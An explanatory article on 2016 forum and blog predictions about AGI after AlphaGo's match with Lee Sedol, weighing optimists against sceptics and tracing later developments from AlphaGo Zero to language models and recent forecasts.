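AlphaGo's rapid improvement between October and March also prompted predictions about AI outside Go. The fullest surviving one from Hacker News is by clickok, who wrote after game one, "expect more of the same, more often, over the coming years". In the version in *Toughts on alphago beating Lee Sedol*, clickok gives three reasons. More people were entering machine learning, and researchers were finding better algorithms. Makers of graphics processors, the chips that did most neural network training, had also begun to treat deep learning (training networks with many layers) as a separate market, which would allow more complex networks and larger datasets.

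In the other surviving copy of the Hacker News comments, clickok says AlphaGo's developer is at the cutting edge of both research and hardware. The hardware claim had more support than was public at the time, because Google only revealed in May 2016 that AlphaGo had played Lee on chips the company had designed for neural networks.

clickok was predicting more results like AlphaGo's and did not mention AGI. None of the surviving HN comments gives a date for AGI or revises one, and with fewer than ten comments, nobody can tell whether the forum as a whole changed its mind.

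Bloggers were less cautious. The one who copied clickok's comments concluded that the "AI train" would go straight through "Humanville station". That turned out to be true of Go, but a program can pass humans at one game and stay far behind them at everything else. In April, *AlphaGo and Our Dystopian AI Future* (2016) described its writer's change from AI sceptic to someone worried that "AI might be for real". It also gave no date.

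Another blogger, who had done research with Monte Carlo tree search, was 75% confident after game four that AGI would arrive in 20 to 40 years, or between 2036 and 2056. After a discussion on Facebook, the blogger made a rare timeline revision from around the match and moved the estimate later. The new estimate was 50% for 30 to 55 years, with the later part of the range more likely.

### The case that AGI was nearer

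The boldest claim came from Slashdot, where mikejuk wrote after game three that "we don't need any big new breakthroughs to get to true AI". In *Alpha Go Takes the Match, 3-0*, mikejuk argued that AlphaGo used nothing dramatically new, only neural networks and reinforcement learning developed from old techniques, yet had done what most experts thought would take decades. mikejuk concluded that the field had been on the right track since the 1980s.

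Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more careful version of the argument in January, after the announcement of the Fan Hui result. According to the copy that user-inactivated posted on Hubski, he did not count Deep Blue or self-driving cars as signs that little time remained before AGI, but he did count AlphaGo. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Traditional search copes badly with Go, and human masters rely on intuition.
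2. People can acquire that intuition because the brain's general way of learning happens to work on Go too.
3. A neural network had now learned something similar, and DeepMind had earlier used a single network design to learn many different Atari video games.
4. Researchers might therefore be getting close to algorithms that generalise as well as the brain's.

Yudkowsky thought the result suggested that human intelligence was less complicated than people had assumed, though he did not claim that deep learning itself would lead to AGI. He named a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs as a possible next sign.

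Users of the community site MetaFilter had a shorter version of the same argument in *Tic-Tac-Toe, 1952; Checkers, 1994; Chess, 1997; Go, 2016* (2016). The user pharm thought AGI might be only one or two algorithmic breakthroughs away. thelonius replied that it would probably arrive at about the same time as commercial fusion reactors, and Devonian added that AGI would probably have designed the reactors.

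A user on LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in AI risk, raised a more serious objection in the thread *[Link] AlphaGo*, saying that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much" because people could have made it about chess. Go players have the same kind of brain as chess players, so anyone impressed by a chess program could have concluded that it had captured something basic about intelligence. But chess programs turned out to be of little use for Go.

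The best reply is that AlphaGo, unlike Deep Blue, used networks that learned from examples and practice, and similar networks could already recognise images and speech. The MetaFilter user leotrotsky made this point when another user called Go no different in kind from chess. It weakens the comparison with chess but doesn't establish step 4, because a method can work on both images and Go without working on everything people do.

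LessWrong users also argued about the brain. One pointed out that it uses the same kind of circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so superhuman vision and superhuman Go suggested that superhuman everything was close. Another replied that a laptop also uses the same circuitry for spreadsheets and video games. Shared hardware does not show how hard the remaining software will be to find, although the first user had meant that the brain learns most of its software by one general method.

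During the match, another user wondered whether Yudkowsky had been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on making advanced AI safe, should rethink its approach. Some people who replied blamed MIRI's taste for mathematically elegant methods. Others objected that a method that merely works is not enough for anyone who needs to know that the result will be safe. They disagreed about what to do if neural networks led to AGI, and their discussion did not produce a date for AGI either.

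### The case that Go was unusually easy to learn

The most prominent reply to mikejuk on Slashdot was titled "That's quite a leap". The commenter said they had heard the same claim every time a computer beat people at a "smart" game, and that each time the result was a program that played one game well.

The sceptics' stronger point was about Go itself, which has four features that suit a machine:

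- **Fixed rules.** The program can work out exactly what the board will look like after any move, so it can search ahead without error.
- **Full information.** Both players see every stone.
- **A clear winner.** Nobody has to decide what counts as success.
- **Unlimited practice.** The program can play itself as often as its computers allow.

The last two features suit reinforcement learning, which has to work out which of a learner's actions led to the result. In Go, it can simply credit every move in a won game and blame every move in a lost one. Many of these judgements will be wrong, but the errors largely cancel out over millions of games. A person deciding whether to change careers gets one attempt and may never find out whether the choice was right.

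One Slashdot commenter cited an article by two IBM researchers, one of whom had worked on Deep Blue. The researchers called most real tasks "messy" because it may be impossible to specify what an action will do, or even what the goal is, and the task may change without warning. A LessWrong user gave the example of the American economy, where data from the 1950s may no longer apply, which limits how much useful training data can ever exist.

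Even unlimited practice doesn't help if the learner never stumbles on success. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that DeepMind's Atari program had done poorly on about a quarter of its games. He suspected that the cause was how it explored: it played the action it rated best and occasionally tried a random one. Suppose a game gives no points until the player makes ten particular moves in a row, each from the 18 that an Atari joystick allows. Random play would succeed once in about 3.6 trillion (18¹⁰) attempts. Langford said that much more efficient ways of exploring existed in theory but were not yet practical with neural networks.

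Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, answered mikejuk's claim directly. Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* quotes him as calling it "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry and supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer, as the icing. The cake itself was unsupervised learning, in which an animal or a machine learns from observation without labels or rewards. AlphaGo had used supervised and reinforcement learning, but LeCun said nobody yet knew how to make the cake.

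The amount of practice AlphaGo needed was another reason for doubt. *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, by a machine learning specialist, said it needed orders of magnitude more positions than a professional sees in a lifetime. In January, a LessWrong user had suggested that the gap was small, since a professional might play through 100,000 games in ten years, or up to 20 million positions, and the human games in AlphaGo's training data contained 29 million positions. Another user objected that 100,000 games in ten years would mean 27 games a day.

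The comparison uses a generous figure for the professional, but it still leaves out most of AlphaGo's training. According to figures in the same thread, DeepMind went through the human positions almost 190 times. It then had the policy network play 1.28 million games, which at 200 moves each contain about 256 million positions, nearly 13 times the professional's total. DeepMind generated many more games for the value network. The specialist was right about the training as a whole, but still expected years of rapid progress and predicted that people would pay attention to the limits of deep learning only once that progress slowed.

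The optimists had two good replies. A Slashdot reader had suggested that a small rule change would make AlphaGo useless, while a master would adapt easily. Somebody answered that AlphaGo could relearn the game by playing itself, whereas the master would have to overcome a lifetime of habits. Others complained that people stopped calling a task AI as soon as a machine could do it, and asked the sceptics to say in advance what would count. One sceptic proposed putting three AIs and three people in constant remote contact for three months, to see whether the people could tell which was which. Most sceptics offered vaguer standards, such as consciousness, or a Go program that would rather cure cancer than play Go.

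DeepMind partly agreed with both sides. In a post on Google's blog after the match, the company described AlphaGo's learning methods as "general purpose" and hoped to use them elsewhere. But it called the win a small but significant step, and said "we’re still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks.

### AlphaGo Zero and its successors

On 10 March, the day of game two, Demis Hassabis told an interviewer that DeepMind would try training AlphaGo without human games. He guessed that training from random play might take a few months. DeepMind published the result, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, according to a timeline from the University of Alberta.

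AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and an untrained network. It played against itself, choosing each move by tree search, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the move the search chose and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. According to commonly quoted figures, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100 games to 0.

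The result showed that AlphaGo's strength did not depend on imitating people, which supported the optimists' view. But AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, so it relied even more heavily on unlimited practice.

In December 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which used the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Langford had wondered whether AlphaGo's approach would carry over to board games where Monte Carlo tree search was less effective, and AlphaZero showed that it could. The optimists were also largely right about changed rules, although DeepMind had to train a new network for each game.

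In December 2018, Hassabis called board games "quite easy in some ways", as quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*. He said a program can readily learn what each move will do, whereas the real world is much trickier.

Later systems managed without each of Go's four advantages, though no single one of these did without all of them:

| Advantage in Go | A later system that lacked it |
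|---|---|
| Fixed rules | MuZero (2019) learned for itself how moves changed a game, and played Go as well as AlphaZero |
| Full information | Libratus (2017) beat leading professionals at two-player poker, with hidden cards |
| A clear winner | InstructGPT (2022) learned from people's judgements of which answers were better |
| Unlimited practice | GPT-3 (2020) learned from a fixed collection of text that people had written |

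### Language models and later forecasts

The systems that brought AGI closer grew mainly out of language models like GPT-3, not game-playing programs. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which requires no human labels. This is close to what LeCun meant by the cake, though he has long doubted that language models can lead to human-level AI. Developers then train the model on good answers, which is the icing, and reward it for better ones, which is the cherry.

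LeCun was therefore right that AlphaGo's methods were not enough. But he also expected the rest to take a long time, a view Castellanos (2017) reported that April in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching*. Two months later, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Whether this makes mikejuk wrong depends on what counts as a big breakthrough. The transformer was new, but it is still a neural network, trained with a method that dates from the 1980s.

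Some of the limits sceptics listed in 2016 did not last. The LessWrong user who objected to Yudkowsky's argument had said that no neural network could learn a task from a single example, as people can. GPT-3 could often pick up a simple task from one or a few examples in its instructions. Yudkowsky's next sign also appeared, though more gradually than he had suggested. Language models were writing short programs by 2021, and they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

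The sceptics' list of Go's advantages still helps explain where reinforcement learning works best. Since 2024, developers have used it heavily on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer and the model can try again as often as necessary. It is harder to use on tasks where people disagree about what a good result is.

clickok's modest prediction has held up best of all, and some forecasters have since made the opposite mistake to the one that sceptics warned about in 2016. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters predict how well AI would do by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected it to solve about 13%, and the best model solved about 50%.

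In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027. That is nine years before the blogger's original range of 2036 to 2056. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and if it does so less than the scenario assumes, the date would be considerably later.
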